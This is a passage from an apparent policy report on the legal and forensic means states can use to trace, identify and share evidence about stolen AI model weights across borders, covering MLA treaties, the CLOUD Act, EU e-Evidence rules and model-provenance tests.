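
State A would not have to rely on the UN Convention if it had a bilateral MLA treaty with C or D. Such a treaty can cover more than a multilateral convention because only two governments have to agree on it. A few states also let each other's police order data directly from cloud companies, which can take days instead of months. But those orders only produce copies of data and leave the stolen model where it is.

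### The US–China agreement

The United States and China signed an MLA agreement in Beijing on June 19, 2000. It covers "criminal matters" without listing offences or setting a minimum sentence (*Agreement between the Government of the United States of America*, 2000, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, a Japanese academic archive). The US Attorney General and China's Ministry of Justice are the central authorities and deal with each other directly.

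Bilateral treaties can cover more than the UN Convention, which matters most when an insider steals a model. For trade-secret theft, the UN Convention usually covers only electronic evidence. Under the US–China agreement, either country can also ask the other to question witnesses, search premises, seize evidence and help with forfeiture. It can ask for its own investigators to attend an interview and ask questions, as far as local law allows.

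The requested state must do "everything in its power" to carry out a request, but it need only search and seize "insofar as national law permits". It may refuse if dual criminality is lacking, if the offence is political, or if helping would harm its security or other essential interests. Before refusing, it must discuss with the requesting state whether it could help under certain conditions, and it must give reasons if it still refuses. It has complete discretion over whether to provide unpublished government records.

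The agreement has no deadline, 24/7 network or rule on preserving data. In urgent cases, a central authority may accept a request by email or in another form, which the sender must normally confirm in writing within 15 days. Either state can ask the other to freeze evidence. A prosecutor could try to use that provision to stop a hosting company from deleting its logs, but the requested state would have no deadline to act.

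If Chinese police seized a disk holding stolen weights, China would have to hand it over once the United States accepted China's conditions, but China could later require the United States to return it. Prosecutors should therefore agree on what will happen to the weights before they accept the disk.

### How well has it worked?

*The Past, Present, and Future of United States-China Mutual Legal Assistance* (Scolaro, 2019) found that few notable cases and a lack of transparency had limited research on the mutual legal assistance agreement between the two countries. The most useful figures come from a US court case about North Korea. In December 2017, the US government subpoenaed records from three Chinese banks, suspecting that a front company had used the banks to move money for a North Korean entity. It made no request under the agreement, expecting that one would fail.

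A US official told the court that the United States had sent China 50 requests for bank records over about a decade. It received no responsive records for 35 of them and found most of the replies to the other 15 inadequate or late. China had answered at most one of the ten most recent requests. China's justice ministry replied that it had provided effective help in many cases and would promptly review a request in this case.

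These figures come from one side of a dispute and concern bank records rather than server logs. The US government also acknowledged that China had sometimes produced satisfactory records. Even so, a prosecutor seeking a stolen model should not count on a quick reply. Han Kun, a Chinese law firm, reports frequent delays and few public cases of China helping a foreign country recover criminal assets.

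In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld contempt orders fining the three banks $50,000 a day each. Two of the banks had US branches, and the third kept accounts at US banks to make dollar payments. A Chinese hosting company with no such US connection could ignore a US subpoena. But if someone paid for stolen weights in dollars through a Chinese bank, investigators might be able to trace the payment with a subpoena even if they could not reach the server.

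### Laws that stop companies from answering

A hosting company in China may be legally unable to help foreign police even if it is willing. Article 4 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on International Mutual Legal Assistance* (2018) forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving evidence or assistance to a foreign state in a criminal case without official approval. It also forbids foreigners from conducting criminal investigations there without approval.

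Article 36 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without approval. A company that breaks this rule faces a warning and a fine of up to one million yuan. If the consequences are serious, the fine can reach five million yuan (roughly $700,000), and the company can lose its business licence.

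Article 36 applies only to data stored in China, but article 4 of the 2018 law has no such limit, so it could stop a company in China from handing over logs it keeps on a server abroad. A local subsidiary of a foreign cloud company would face the same restriction.

Countries without an MLA treaty with China must send requests through diplomatic channels and promise similar help in return. They are also less protected against refusal, because the 2018 law lets China refuse if its authorities are already investigating the same crime. Under the US–China agreement, an ongoing investigation lets China delay help but not refuse it. China can refuse because of its own proceedings only after they end in a final decision on the same suspect and offence.

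US law restricts companies too, though much less broadly. Section 2702 of the US Code's criminal title forbids companies that offer communication or remote computing services to the public from disclosing the contents of customers' communications, subject to exceptions (OpenJurist, *18 USC 2702*). This generally covers files customers upload for storage, so model weights in a US cloud account should count as content. The company could not give them to foreign police, or to the laboratory that owns them, just because they asked.

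Other customer records receive less protection. The version of the law on GovInfo, the US government's publications site, lets a company disclose them to anyone "other than a governmental entity". In this law, that term means an American authority, so a US cloud company could voluntarily tell British police who rented a server and when they logged in. To get the weights, the police would need MLA or an order under an agreement that lifts the ban.

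### Agreements under the CLOUD Act

Congress created that exception in the CLOUD Act of March 2018. According to the US Department of Justice's *CLOUD Act Resources*, MLA requests for electronic evidence had risen sharply, and many had no connection with the United States except that an American company held the data. The act lets the US government make agreements under which each country's authorities can order data directly from providers in the other.

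Few countries are likely to qualify. The Attorney General must certify that a partner protects privacy and civil liberties. The partner must also have adequate cybercrime laws, which it can show by joining the Budapest Convention or having similar domestic laws, according to PolicyRisk's *Executive agreements on access to data by foreign governments*. The agreement with the United Kingdom took effect in October 2022. The agreement with Australia took effect on January 30, 2024 (Attorney-General of Australia, *Data Access Agreement*, 2024).

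Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cloud Act Agreement between the Governments of the U.S., United Kingdom*, a British order would work like this:

1. British authorities obtain an order under British law, subject to review by a judge or another independent authority.
2. A designated British office checks that the order complies with the agreement, certifies it and sends it to the US company.
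3. The company sends the data straight back. No American judge has to approve the order first.
4. If the company thinks the agreement does not apply, it can object to the British office and then to the US government, which can take the order out of the agreement.

The agreement removes legal obstacles to disclosure, but an order is binding only under the law of the state that issued it. A company with no business or assets in Britain might therefore be free to comply with a British order but have little reason to.

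Orders can cover any offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years in the issuing state, and the agreement does not require the conduct to be a crime in both countries. Britain could use an order to investigate fraud by abuse of position, which carries up to ten years, but not simple unauthorised access, which carries up to two. Orders can reach "computer data stored or processed for a user", which on a plain reading includes model weights in cloud storage or on a rented server.

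The limits on who can be targeted may cause more trouble. Britain may not target US citizens, permanent residents or companies, wherever they are, or anyone in the United States. The United States may not target anyone in Britain or companies registered there, but it may target a British citizen who is abroad. The US Department of Justice's *Cloud Act Agreement Between the Governments of the U.S. and Australia* is more even, protecting citizens, permanent residents and companies on both sides, as well as anyone located in the receiving state.

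If a foreign thief rents the server through a shell company registered in the receiving state, investigators may therefore have to use MLA instead. They can still ask the provider directly to preserve the data. Both agreements allow preservation requests for any crime, and, as worded, their limits on targets apply only to disclosure orders.

When a theft crosses several borders, an order may target a foreigner in a third country. The issuing state must then normally notify that country, unless notice could harm the investigation, national security or human rights. The issuing state also needs the receiving state's consent before giving another government data it obtained through an order.

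### The EU's e-Evidence Regulation

The EU has a similar system for its own members, with fixed deadlines and large fines. Under the e-Evidence Regulation (available on the legal database Lexaris), a judicial authority in one member state can send an order to a service provider in another. It has applied in every member state except Denmark since August 18, 2026. That includes Ireland, which had not ratified the Budapest Convention by May.

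The Regulation also applies to companies based outside the EU that offer services in the EU. A companion directive requires them to appoint a representative in the EU to receive orders, according to EUR-Lex's *Electronic evidence in criminal proceedings*. The orders cover data wherever the company stores it. A hosting company in Asia with many European customers could therefore have to produce logs from a server there or face a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide turnover.

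| | US–UK and US–Australia agreements | EU e-Evidence Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Offence | Maximum sentence of at least three years | Any offence for customer details; at least three years, or a listed offence such as hacking, for logs and files |
| Deadline | None in the agreements; the order or national law may set one | 10 days, or eight hours in an emergency |
| Data | Stored files, communications, logs and customer details | Any digital data the provider stores |
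| Weights in a customer's cloud storage | Covered, on a plain reading | Covered, on a plain reading |
| Preservation | Directly from the provider, for any crime | 60 days, which the issuing authority can extend by 30 |

Trade-secret theft in Germany usually carries a maximum sentence of three years, which is enough here but too low for the UN Convention's duty to share evidence to apply. "Emergency" has much the same narrow meaning as under the UN Convention, but it expressly includes threats to critical infrastructure that would put people in danger.

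A service that processes data for its users falls under the Regulation only if storage is "a defining component" of the service. A rented server with its own disk should meet this test. A company that sells answers from a stolen model probably would not, because its customers do not pay it to store data.

Courts must normally send an order to the company that controls the data, even if another company stores it. They may send the order directly to the storage company if contacting the controller could harm the investigation, as it would if the controller were the thief.

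An order for logs or files usually also goes to the authorities in the state where the provider or its representative is based, and they have 10 days to refuse it. They need not be told if the crime took place in the issuing state and the person whose data the court wants lives there. One ground for refusal is that the conduct is not a crime in their own state, but this does not apply to certain categories of offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years.

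A US cloud company could receive an EU order for model weights that section 2702 forbids it to disclose. The EU and the United States resumed talks on an agreement in March 2023, but the Justice Department's resource page lists none. The company would have 10 days to object. If it did, the data would stay preserved while a court in the issuing state weighed US interests against the needs of the investigation. A Chinese company could object in the same way, but if the court upheld the order, the company would have to break either Chinese or EU law.

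There is little evidence yet of how well this works. Member states began collecting statistics in August 2026, and the European Commission's first annual compilation is not due until June 2028.

### What an order cannot do

When a provider complies with an order, police get a copy of the weights, but the customer still has one. Neither the CLOUD Act agreements nor the Regulation lets foreign police lock or delete a file. Once the provider has preserved the evidence, investigators can suggest that it close the account, which its terms of service may allow. For an enforceable seizure, they need help from the state where the server is.

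An order to a cloud company would not cover a company that runs a stolen model in its own data centre for its own use, because that company is not providing a cloud service to anyone. Local police would have to search the building instead. When the stolen model is held by a cloud provider, but the thief encrypted the files and kept the key, the provider may be able to hand over only unreadable files.

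Even a large fine is little threat to a small hosting company in a state that won't cooperate if the company has no staff, assets or customers in the state that issued the order.

### The example with different treaties

In the earlier timeline, A learns on day 3 that the weights went to C, and C's hosting company deletes its logs on day 30. How much A can do in those 27 days depends on which treaties it has.

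Suppose A and B have a direct-order agreement like the one between the United Kingdom and the United States, with B in the role of the United States. A could have B's hosting company preserve the account on the first night without going through B's 24/7 contact. A could not order the company to hand over the files while the engineer was changing planes in B, because the agreement protects anyone located there. Once the engineer had flown home to D, A could send the order. It would normally have to notify D, but could withhold the notice if it feared that D's intelligence agency would warn the engineer.

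If the engineer rented both servers from the same company in B, A could also use this agreement to order the logs for the server in C, because the agreement covers data that the company possesses or controls. But if C has a law like China's, the company's staff in C might break it by helping.

**EU membership.** If A, B and C were all EU members, A could send an order directly to the hosting company in C on day 5. The company would have to preserve the logs as soon as it received the order. Unless C's authorities objected, it would also have to produce them by day 15, which is 15 days before they were due to be deleted. If C were outside the EU but the hosting company had a representative in the EU, A could use the same procedure, though a conflict with C's law could delay the result.

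If only B and C were members, B could not use an EU order just to answer A's request for assistance, because the Regulation excludes proceedings opened for that purpose. But B could open its own investigation into the use of its server and send an order to C as part of that case.

If A and C had a bilateral MLA treaty like the US–China agreement, A could email C on day 3 and ask it to freeze the logs. If C accepted the email, A would have until day 18 to confirm the request in writing. The treaty would require C to act promptly but would not guarantee that it acted before day 30.

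A **bilateral MLA treaty with D** is the only one of these arrangements that would let A ask for a search of the company's own data centre. D could seize the machines, question the staff and send A the evidence. But a search request should describe the place as precisely as possible, and without the logs from C, A may not know which company has the model. Even with the right address, A would depend on D's police to carry out the search and on D's government to allow it.

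## How can stolen weights be traced and identified?

State A's investigators can look for the company in State D by following the copy from server to server through transfer logs, rental records and payments, or by testing a suspicious model for signs that it derives from the stolen one. Logs connect people and machines to a transfer but seldom show what the files contained. A test can link two models but cannot show who copied the weights or how they got abroad.

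### Following the copy

Different companies hold the records for each stage, and A needs a legal basis for obtaining each one:

| Stage | Record | Holder | How A could obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the laboratory | Who opened the weight files; outgoing transfers | The laboratory | The laboratory's consent or a domestic order |
| Server in B | Customer details, logins, connection logs, the disk | Hosting company in B | Preservation request, then a formal MLA request under the Budapest Convention |
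| From B to C | Traffic data identifying the provider in C | Hosting company in B | Quick disclosure under article 30 |
| Server in C | Customer details, logins, outgoing traffic | Hosting company in C | Voluntary help or a bilateral MLA treaty |
| Payment for the servers | The payer's identity | Bank, card company or cryptocurrency exchange | A domestic order if the company operates in A; otherwise an MLA request |
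| The engineer's online accounts | Logins, messages, stored files | Email or cloud provider | A direct order where an agreement allows it; otherwise an MLA request |
| Company in D | Stored files, training records, staff messages | The company | A search by D's police, under a bilateral treaty or voluntarily |

Investigators connect the stages by matching records that different companies kept independently. The laboratory's logs might show that the engineer's account read the weight files and that one terabyte then left for an address in B. If the hosting company's logs show one terabyte arriving from the laboratory over the same 2.2 hours, the match in address, time and volume is hard to explain unless both logs recorded the same transfer. The same comparison can link B's outgoing traffic to C's incoming traffic.

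A thief can weaken the match by compressing the files, splitting them among several servers or sending them slowly over weeks. Encryption hides a transfer's contents but not its size. The engineer could also carry the weights home on a portable drive, and the last trace may then be the laboratory's record that somebody connected a drive, if it keeps such records.

Payment records can identify an engineer who rented a server under a false name, because banks and many cryptocurrency exchanges must verify their customers' identities. A recovery email address or a repeated login address can also connect the rental to accounts the engineer uses openly.

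### Exact copies

Investigators can confirm an exact copy by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short strings that software calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common standard, produces a hash of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, whatever the file's size. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody has publicly produced two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If a file on the server in C has the same hash as the laboratory's file, a court can treat them as identical. US federal rules of evidence let a qualified person authenticate copied data by certifying that the hashes match.

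Hash matching fails if the file has changed at all. Changing one of the eight trillion bits in a one-terabyte file changes about half the bits of the hash, although the model would behave almost exactly as before. A hash therefore cannot distinguish a lightly altered copy from an unrelated file. One step of further training changes the hash, as does saving the weights in another format or at lower precision.

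Developers usually split a large model across many files. A laboratory should record a hash for each file, because one unaltered file would still match even if the others had been changed. Hashes are likely to work best on the servers in B and C, where the engineer had little reason to modify the model. If the company in D has trained the model further, it may no longer have any file that matches.

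### Comparing altered weights

If somebody has altered the files, investigators can compare the numbers inside them. They need the suspect's weights to do this, which means a search in D unless the company has published its model.

The simplest method treats each model's weights as a long list of numbers and calculates the cosine similarity between the two lists. The score is 1 if the lists are identical or differ only in scale, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, usually changes each weight only slightly, so the score stays high. But a thief can also prune a model, deleting parts to make it smaller and cheaper to run.

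*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested several measures on pruned versions of Llama-2-7b, including some that had been trained further. Direct weight similarity almost disappeared, while the *AttnDiff* (2026) method, which compares the attention mechanisms that relate words in a text to one another, remained stable on all the pruned models.

A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing how similar unrelated models would be. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, solve this with a statistical test. Training starts from random numbers, and they test whether two models started from separate random draws. The test relies on hidden units, small components within a layer whose order makes no difference to the model's output:

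1. Measure how similar the two models' weights are, position by position.
2. Shuffle the hidden units of the laboratory's model, moving their connections with them. The model works as before, but its units no longer line up with the suspect's.
3. Measure the similarity again, and repeat with new shuffles.
4. Count how often a shuffled version is at least as similar as the original.

If the models are independent, the original order should do no better than a shuffled one. If it beats all of 99 shuffles, the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models are independent, is 1/100. Zhu and colleagues get much smaller p-values without millions of shuffles by matching each hidden unit to its closest counterpart in the other model, measuring how well the matches preserve the original order, and then combining the results from all the layers.

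Researchers compared 21 public models with the same seven-billion-weight design and identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. For Llama 2 and its descendants, the p-values were too small for the software to represent, while unrelated models gave ordinary values such as 0.25 and 0.60. This was true even of Llemma, a descendant further trained on 750 billion tokens (words or parts of words), or 37.5% as many as in Llama 2's original training.

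To check for false matches, Zhu and colleagues also trained two models on the same data from different random starts. The lowest value in any test was 0.027, far from the results for related models. They also examined the Mistral model that leaked in 2024 and confirmed that it derived from Meta's Llama 2. This shows the method works on leaked weights, although they compared the leaked model with a public model, not a developer's secret original.

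A thief can defeat the exact test by shuffling the hidden units without harming the model, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second test. It aligns two sets of connections in each layer separately and checks whether the alignments agree, because a thief would have to shuffle both sets in the same way to keep the model working. The test still worked after they replaced the main processing block of a layer with a newly trained one, and it can compare models of different designs. Its output behaved like a p-value in experiments on 141 unrelated pairs, but there is no mathematical proof that it always will.

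Both tests treat a distilled model as independent because its training started from its own random weights. A positive result therefore contradicts any claim by the company in D that it only distilled the laboratory's model. But the tests do not show which model came first, or whether both descend from a third. If a laboratory built its model on a public one, its model would match all others built on the same one. The laboratory should keep dated hashes of its model's intermediate versions to show where the model came from and when.

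### Forensic watermarks

A laboratory can prepare for a theft by hiding a message in the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) tested a 128-bit message that records when the laboratory stored a copy and where, such as the data centre or server. The method adds an error-correcting code, then stores the resulting bits by slightly changing randomly chosen weights in one layer. This takes a tenth of a second on one AI chip once the weights and data are loaded.

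After fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the hidden bits were wrong, and the error-correcting code recovered the whole message. This was a mild test, since Llemma's further training was about 600,000 times as long. The experiment also did not test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark.

If the watermark survives, it can help trace stolen weights as well as identify them. A laboratory that puts a different watermark in each server's copy can tell which copy the thief took, and can then check who had access to that server. But the laboratory must have added the watermarks before the theft, and it needs the suspect's weights to read them.

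### Testing a model through its answers

If the company in D sells access to its model, investigators can test it without seeing the weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) gave models the same random openings of text and compared the next token that each produced (*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*). Suppose the suspect model agrees with the laboratory's on 1,500 of 3,000 prompts. Investigators need to compare that 50% with how often the suspect agrees with unrelated models, known as controls. If the closest control agrees on only 35%, a statistical test can show that the difference is too large to be chance.

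The researchers ran the method on more than 600 public models of up to four billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the matches it reported were correct, and it found 80–90% of the derived models. The choice of controls made a large difference. With only four controls, the share of correct matches fell to 55% on one set of models and below 10% on a more varied set. Using more prompts uncovered more derived models but also produced more false matches, because the test began to detect similarities unrelated to derivation. When they named the suspected parent in advance, as a laboratory would, nearly all reported matches were correct.

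*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) points out that unrelated models can answer ordinary questions identically because they share public knowledge. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, avoid much of this problem by looking for shared mistakes, as a teacher might when two students hand in the same wrong answers. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, they select 40 that the original model consistently gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model seldom does. They ask the suspect model each question with the options in four different orders and calculate how often it makes the same mistake.

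Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, including 98 related pairs. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs, Stemma detected 87.8% of related ones. Under the same conditions, the method of Nikolić and colleagues detected 19.4%. Much of the gap came from differences in the text that chat services wrap around a user's question before passing it to the model. When the researchers removed that text, the best older method detected 81.6% of related pairs, against 89.8% for Stemma. A company could still evade Stemma by changing its model's answers to the public question set, a tactic the researchers did not test.

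A laboratory can also use its own training records to test whether a suspect model derives from its own. Developers normally shuffle their training data, and models tend to memorize later examples better than earlier ones. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, measured the probability a suspect model assigned to each training example and compared this with the order in which the original model had seen them. Because that order is random, an independent model would match it only by chance. The p-value was at most one in 100 million for all but six of the more than 40 fine-tuned models tested, which had one to 12 billion weights.

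The correlations are only 0.001 to 0.1 on unmodified models, so the test needs many queries. Kuditipudi and colleagues used 100,000 tokens for one family of models and five million for others. The test works best when the service reveals its word probabilities, though the researchers also got low p-values by estimating these from the text alone. Developers may not want to disclose their training data to outsiders, so the researchers suggest using only a part the developer is willing to share, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

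None of these query tests reliably separates theft from distillation. The Stemma experiment counts distilled models as related. The training-order test checks whether a suspect model is independent of the original training run, and a model trained on the original's answers is not fully independent of that run. A positive result could therefore come from distillation, which may not be a crime in D.

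### Planted fingerprints

A laboratory can also train its model to give an unusual reply to a secret prompt. Anyone who knows the prompt can use it to test a suspicious service. Early designs include Instructional Fingerprinting, which uses rare strings of characters, and Chain&Hash, which uses ordinary questions and fixes the answers with a hash so that the owner can prove it chose them beforehand.

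Experiments give conflicting results on how well these older designs survive further training. In *PREE* (2025), both almost disappeared after large-scale fine-tuning. *KinGuard* (2026) found that two passes over datasets of 6,000 to 52,000 examples erased Chain&Hash and made Instructional Fingerprinting unreliable. In *DNF* (2026), two rounds of training with 5,000 examples each reduced Chain&Hash's success rate to 0%, but Instructional Fingerprinting still worked every time. The amount of further training probably explains part of the difference. All three papers propose rival designs, so their comparisons with older methods deserve some caution.

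Newer fingerprints can also fade. The one in *ForgetMark* (2026) weakened as fine-tuning accumulated, while PREE's still worked more than half the time. Even a success rate of half could be strong evidence if the laboratory planted 20 secret prompts and ten produced the planned replies. Getting none of the planned replies does not clear the company, since further training may have erased the fingerprint.

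Once the laboratory uses a secret prompt, the company can find it in its query logs and block it, so the laboratory should plant several and try a few at a time.

### False matches

Suppose a test has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so it wrongly flags one unrelated model in 1,000. A laboratory that runs it on 5,000 models should expect about five false matches, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. The table assumes that exactly one of the models is stolen and that the test has a 90% chance of detecting it.

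| Models tested | False-positive rate | Innocent models flagged, on average | Chance that a flagged model is the stolen one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1% | 50 | 2% |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 5 | 15% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.09 | 91% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.009 | 99% |

The same result is therefore much stronger evidence if logs or payments have already narrowed the list to ten companies. Investigators who started by searching every public model should disclose how many they tested. They should also check any match with a different kind of test, because repeating the first one may reproduce the error. For example, two medical models may resemble each other because their developers used the same data.

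Investigators can use the tests with exact p-values to screen many models with little risk of a chance match. At a threshold of one in 100 million, testing 5,000 unrelated models would produce 0.00005 false matches on average. A false match would be much more likely to come from a technician mixing up two files than from chance.

A claimed error rate of 0.1% also needs enough data to support it. Zhang and colleagues tested 672 unrelated pairs, on which a method with that rate would be expected to make less than one error. An experiment of this size can support a claim of a 1% error rate, but not 0.1%.

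### What would a court require?

The standard of proof depends on the stage of the case. A judge deciding whether to allow a search usually needs reasonable grounds for suspicion, which a query test combined with transfer logs might provide, but a conviction requires much stronger evidence.

In US federal courts, the party that calls an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on reliable methods, reliably applied. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors for judges to consider: whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, its known error rate, the standards for using it, and whether experts generally accept it. The independence tests do well on error rates because the exact version has a mathematical proof. General acceptance is harder to show for methods this new.

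The largest models that Zhu and colleagues tested had 70 billion weights, and the query experiments went no higher than 14 billion, so a defence lawyer could reasonably ask for error rates on models with a trillion weights. A laboratory could supply some of this evidence by running the tests on its own fine-tuned versions and on unrelated models of similar size.

Courts have already dealt with the risk of misunderstanding a match. In *Doheny and Adams* (1996), the English Court of Appeal warned against treating the rarity of a DNA profile as the probability that the defendant is innocent. It suggested telling jurors, where the figures supported it, that only four or five men in the country could have left the sample and that the defendant was one of them. A jury needs much the same explanation when a match comes from a search of 5,000 models.

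At least one court has relied on a comparison of two models. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled on March 31, 2025 that Yiruike had used the architecture and parameters of a Douyin model that turns photos and videos into animated characters, according to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025). The court found the two models nearly identical in architecture and in the data of their convolutional layers, which process images. Yiruike did not submit evidence of substantial differences. The court held that Yiruike's use of the Douyin model was unfair competition but that copyright did not protect the model.

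The ruling suggests that at least one Chinese court will accept a comparison of weights as evidence that a company took a model. But the case was a civil one about a small visual-effects model, and National Law Review does not mention a statistical test or an error rate. The court could also count Yiruike's silence against the company. In a criminal trial, the prosecution would normally have to rule out innocent explanations itself.

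Zhang and colleagues warn against using Stemma's scores as the sole basis for attribution or enforcement, which is sensible advice for every query test. The prosecution should commission an independent expert, set the threshold before running the test and report the results for control models too. The defence will want to repeat the test, so its expert will need access to the laboratory's weights under suitable protection.

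### Finding the company in D

Query tests could help A even if C's logs are gone. If the laboratory notices that a new service in D resembles its own model, it can run the 160 Stemma queries as an ordinary customer and then test for a planted fingerprint. If A's police opened an account under a false name instead, D might object that they were investigating on its territory without permission.

A positive result would give A a company to name in an MLA request. A should ask D's police to copy the weights and training records, and an expert could then run an independence test. The training records might also show whether the company started training from random weights or from an already trained model.

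A match would still not prove that the company knew the weights were stolen. A would need messages and payment records showing what the company's staff knew, and it would need D's help to get those too. If D refuses the search, A has only the query results and whatever logs it has collected, and the company can claim that it distilled the model rather than copying the weights.

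## How can states share evidence without exposing the model again?

To prove that the model in State D came from the laboratory in State A, prosecutors may have to show the original to others. Foreign police, a judge, defence lawyers and their experts may ask for the weights or the laboratory's security logs. Anyone who receives the weights has a complete, working model. The logs are less valuable but still sensitive, because they can reveal where the laboratory keeps its weights, who can access them and what its monitoring misses.

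State A can reduce the risk by sharing less. Nobody can rebuild a model from a 64-character hash, so A can send State B a list of hashes and let B's police check the seized files. A log extract covering the 2.2 hours of the transfer exposes much less than a month of records. But if the thief has altered the files, the hashes no longer match, and somebody has to compare the seized weights with the originals.

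### Conditions on confidentiality and use

Under Article 28 of the Budapest Convention, B, as the requested state, can send evidence on the condition that A keep it confidential or use it only in the case named in the request. If A cannot accept a condition, it must promptly tell B, which then decides whether to send the evidence anyway. A condition that A accepts is binding, and B may ask A to explain how it has used the material. If the two states have an MLA treaty, its rules normally apply instead.

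In a model theft, much of the sensitive material travels the other way, from A to B. Article 27 lets A ask B to keep a request and its contents secret, except where B must disclose them to carry it out. Article 26 may protect A better, because a state that sends information without being asked can first set binding conditions on it. A could therefore keep its formal request short and send the log extract separately under Article 26. This is an inference from the article's wording, and the approach works best if B has opened its own investigation, which the extract could help.

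The UN Convention, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, has similar rules. A state must respect the sender's restrictions on unsolicited information and comply with any conditions it accepts in return for help. In both cases, it may still disclose evidence that helps an accused person, but it must notify the sender beforehand and consult if asked. In exceptional cases where advance notice is impossible, it must inform the sender without delay.

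The Budapest Convention does not state this exception, but the commentary published with it treats the exception as implied. The commentary also notes that material used in a public trial has effectively entered the public domain. B should therefore assume that a defence lawyer may eventually see whatever it sends.

### Trade secrets and classified evidence in court

In US trade-secret cases, Section 1835 requires the judge to make the orders needed to keep the stolen secret confidential, consistent with the rules of procedure. Before ordering disclosure, the judge must let the owner explain under seal why the material should stay secret. Prosecutors can appeal immediately if the judge orders disclosure anyway.

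A protective order could limit access to named lawyers and experts, who would inspect the weights on a computer with no network connection and take no copies away. US law already imposes similar limits for child sexual abuse images. The defence may examine the images at a government facility, but the court must refuse to give the defence a copy as long as that access is adequate. Congress has not extended this rule to model weights, but a judge could order the same arrangement.

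The charge also affects how much the defence needs to see. In *United States v. Hsu* (1998), prosecutors accused the defendants of attempting and conspiring to steal a method of making the cancer drug Taxol. A federal appeals court held that the defendants had no right to see the method in order to argue that it was not a trade secret, because an attempt to steal a trade secret can be a crime even if the information turns out not to be one. Charging the engineer with attempt might therefore keep the weights out of the case. This would not work if the prosecution relied on comparing weights to identify the engineer's copy.

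A judge in A can punish a local lawyer who breaks a protective order, but has little power over an expert in B or D. Courts in D would apply their own rules. China's criminal procedure law, for example, requires confidentiality for evidence containing commercial secrets and allows a closed hearing if a party asks for one. A closed hearing keeps out the public and competitors, but D's officials would still see the evidence.

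Private laboratories' weights are not normally classified, but evidence about their theft, such as an intercepted message from D's intelligence agency, may be. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a US judge can review such material privately and approve replacing it with a summary or a written admission of the facts it would prove. A replacement used at trial must leave the defendant with substantially the same ability to mount a defence. If no replacement meets that standard and the government still refuses to disclose the original, the judge can dismiss the charge or the whole case.

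### Testing by a neutral expert

A neutral expert could load both sets of weights onto an offline machine, compare them using a method A and B had agreed on in advance, and give each side only the scores and error rates. The original weights could stay at the laboratory if B's officers brought the seized copy there and kept control of the disk. One of the independence tests compares models layer by layer, so the expert might need only a few layers, which would not run as a model.

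This arrangement would also protect the company in D. If the company is innocent, its weights are its own trade secret, and it has good reason not to show them to a competitor or the competitor's government.

Neither cybercrime convention provides for a neutral expert, so the states would have to agree on one or a court would have to appoint one, as US federal judges can. The expert's result alone may not satisfy the court. In *Rowe and Davis v. United Kingdom* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that some evidence may be withheld from the defence, but held that prosecutors may not withhold it without telling the trial judge. If the match is central to the case, the defence's expert should be able to repeat the test on the same machine.

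### Who keeps a recovered copy?

B's police would normally keep the disk they seized, because every transfer gives the defence another chance to argue that somebody changed it. But investigators also copy the disk. If A and B each keep a master copy, a working copy and a backup, there are six official copies before the defence receives one, compared with three stolen copies in B, C and D.

B could instead keep a single encrypted copy and split the key with A, so that neither state could open the files alone. A register would record each time the files were opened and who was present. The agreement should forbid running the model except for a specified test.

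Police already take custody of stolen data on this scale. On September 30, 2026, authorities took over the leak site of KillSec, a group that stole files and threatened to publish them. In *Police Target KillSec Ransomware Group with Arrests and Seizures*, Muncaster (2026) reports that the authorities seized five servers and kept at least 110 terabytes of stolen data from being exposed, about as much as 110 copies of the model in the example. The data was also evidence, so they could not simply erase it all. Investigators were examining it for signs of further victims, attacks and suspects, according to *Teenager Suspected of Leading KillSec Ransomware Group* (Albanian Daily News, 2026).

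After the last appeal is over, officials can wipe the disk, destroy the encryption key or shred the hardware. An officer from the other state should watch and sign a record that identifies the disk and the copy. Officials should also do this for backups, the expert's machine and any copy held by a court. Neither convention requires this, so the states should agree on it before B sends any weights.

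Even a perfect record shows only that one device no longer holds the model. In February 2024, police from ten countries took down 34 servers in an operation against the ransomware group LockBit (Eurojust, 2024). Britain's National Crime Agency said some of the data it found belonged to victims who had paid a ransom, so paying had not ensured deletion. If the company in D promises to delete the weights, A should ask for an inspection of its storage and backups and keep looking for other copies.

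### How a joint investigation team works

A joint investigation team replaces most of A's separate MLA requests to B with one agreement:

1. Prosecutors compare their cases and decide whether to work together. In Europe they often meet through Eurojust.
2. They define the scope. Eurojust (2018) suggests referring to a list of targets, a particular criminal method or the case numbers of the national investigations.
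3. The authorities that each state has empowered to do so sign the agreement. Some states also require their central authority to sign or approve it.
4. When the team needs a search in B, its members from B ask their own authorities to carry it out under B's law.
5. The members from B pass the results directly to their colleagues from A.

No separate request is needed because B's authorities are searching on behalf of B's members of the joint team, as they would in a domestic case, and the agreement already allows them to share what they find. But the Council of Europe warns in its commentary on the Second Additional Protocol that some authorities may lack the power to act for another state without a formal request. A's courts also apply their own rules on admitting the evidence.

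States can use several legal bases:

| Legal basis | Available to | Offences | Evidence without separate requests? |
|---|---|---|---|
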